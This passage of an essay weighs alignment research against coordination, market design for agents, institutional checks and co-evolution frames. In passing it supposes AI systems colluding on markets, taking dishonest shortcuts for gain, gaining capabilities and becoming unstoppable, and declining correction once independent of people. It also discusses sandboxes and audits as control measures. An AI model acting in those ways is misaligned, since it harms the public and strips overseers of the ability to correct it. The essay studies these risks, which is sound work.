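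But a problem isn't important just because it is easy to study. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger write that concentrating on one person and one AI is tempting, partly because it is conceptually simpler, but can be misleading. Alignment researchers face the same temptation, because raising a score on a test of deception is easier than finding out whether the test measures what we care about.

The automated-researchers study also weakens the fourth premise. If Claude can do the easily measured part of alignment for $4 an hour, people should probably spend their time on the parts that are harder to measure, or on problems outside alignment. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix the faults that annoy their customers, so that work may happen even if nobody prioritizes it.

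Suppose a good future requires both that AI systems are aligned, which has an 80 per cent chance, and that people coordinate well enough to restrain competition, which has a 20 per cent chance. If these are independent, the chance of both is 16 per cent. Improving the odds of alignment by five percentage points raises it to 17 per cent, while the same improvement in coordination raises it to 20 per cent. Alignment research is therefore the better choice only if the same effort would improve the odds of alignment by more than four times as much as it would improve the odds of coordination.

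If the two chances were reversed, alignment would be the better choice even if progress on it were somewhat harder. So showing that alignment is necessary isn't enough to justify putting the next researcher on it. The case also requires an estimate of how likely alignment is to succeed without that researcher, and the people who think alignment is most urgent tend to think it will probably fail.

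### Many people and many machines

Several writers want to replace alignment with a different frame, or at least supplement it with one. The planning office with forty thousand objections is a useful test of these proposals, because every assistant there did what its user wanted.

Critch and Krueger want researchers to study how several people can share control of one or more AI systems. At the planning office, this might mean designing an assistant that answers to the residents, the council and the people who need flats, and can find a plan most of them would accept. They sort problems by how many human parties and AI systems are involved, and think research has concentrated too much on problems with one of each.

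They also describe a danger that might remain even if each team aligned its own system. One group runs a powerful AI that helps people develop software but lacks some crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm. The AI learns about it, gains the missing ability, and becomes unstoppable. Neither group thought it had a dangerous system to align, because neither had built one on its own.

People may deal with such problems when they arise. Governments banned CFCs, and engineers with no formal hierarchy agreed on the rules that run the internet. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know whether this will happen with AI. They recommend doing the technical work in advance in case it doesn't, so they oppose "alignment first" but not alignment itself. Their research programme starts with whether one person can understand, instruct and control one AI, then extends this to larger groups.

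### Rules for markets of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the first AI able to do everything people can do may be a network of more limited agents. For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could have produced alone. Nobody would have built the general intelligence that resulted, and people might not notice that it existed.

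They would therefore have engineers and regulators design the markets in which agents deal with one another. The agents would work in a "sandbox", an environment separated from the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and others had distinguished sealed sandboxes from those that let some things through. Within the sandbox, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a sudden surge of activity would trigger an automatic pause. Agents would pay for the trouble they cause others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95 per cent the same as what was already there would pay a high fee.

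This frame gives the planning office the most direct solution, which is to charge a small fee for each objection or limit how many one person can file. It addresses a harm that no change to an individual assistant would fix.

Even so, the market proposal presupposes alignment. Tomašev and colleagues write that the agents in the market "must all be individually aligned", and their own measures show why. They suggest that an agent should put up a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it for misbehaving. Suppose the deposit is $1,000 and a dishonest shortcut would earn $200. The shortcut is a bad bet for the owner if the chance of losing the deposit is above 20 per cent. But the deposit, like a fine or fee, penalises the owner. It influences the agent only if the agent cares about its owner's money or the owner can control the agent.

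The evolution objection also applies to this proposal, both to the agents and to the markets they trade in. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so agents that undergo them may lose customers to agents that don't. Tomašev and colleagues want certificates that let safe agents charge more. But markets compete too, and owners may move their agents to one with lower fees and fewer checks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also call for international rules, which somebody must be able to enforce.

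### Courts and auditors

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and present their frame as an alternative. In the usual method of alignment, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. Evans and his coauthors compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can scale to billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because judges, lawyers and jurors have defined roles, whoever fills them. They call the equivalent for AI "institutional alignment".

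Someone who accepted this would spend less time training models and more time designing roles with the power to check one another. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software treats some groups unfairly, and a court's AI might review the government's own systems. Without such AIs, they say, business graduates with spreadsheets would have to catch AI systems colluding on the stock market. At the planning office, one AI could speak for the families who would live in the flats, while another summarised the objections and a human official decided.

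They are right that institutions can reduce how virtuous each member needs to be. For example, a shop doesn't need perfectly honest cashiers if someone else counts the till.

But the systems that do the checking have to be honest. Evans and colleagues want auditing systems to have "explicitly invested values" such as transparency and due process, and alignment researchers are trying to learn how to give an AI particular values. Checks and balances also work best when people in different roles have different interests and make different mistakes. If the company, the labour department and the court all use the same model, they may all have the same blind spot. Institutional alignment could let people manage with less reliable agents, but it still requires alignment, as well as agents that differ from one another.

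### An alignment problem that never ends

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment is ongoing work, like raising children, staying married or keeping the peace between countries, rather than a problem a clever team could solve by publishing a solution. It gives two reasons: people disagree about whose wishes AI should follow, and both people and AI systems will keep changing. The post suggests replacing the word "alignment" with "Successfully Navigating AI Co-evolution".

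Disagreement about whose wishes to follow is more of a problem for alignment with human values in general than for alignment with a principal. One commenter also points out that most societies have a rough answer: adults may generally do as they like unless they harm others. AI companies' rules for their users are much the same.

The point about change is good and fits the evidence that each new generation of AI needs checking again. But a task can need both a solution and maintenance. Engineers have to work out how to build a bridge that won't collapse, and then inspect it for as long as it stands.

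Co-evolution is the vaguest of these frames about what to do. The planning office would presumably change its rules, see how residents and their assistants responded, and change them again. That is sensible, but any competent council would try it anyway. The writer doesn't want to abandon alignment research either, and says we need the best techniques we can get.

The comparisons also leave out the leverage that keeps people negotiating. Either spouse can leave a marriage, and countries can make trouble for each other. The writer notes that the most stable alliances are between very unequal partners, such as France and Monaco, and fears that humanity would be in Monaco's position. A ten-year-old has to listen to her parents partly because she can't yet support herself. If AI systems no longer needed anything from us, we could keep correcting them only if they accepted correction anyway, and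 getting them to do that is a job for alignment research.
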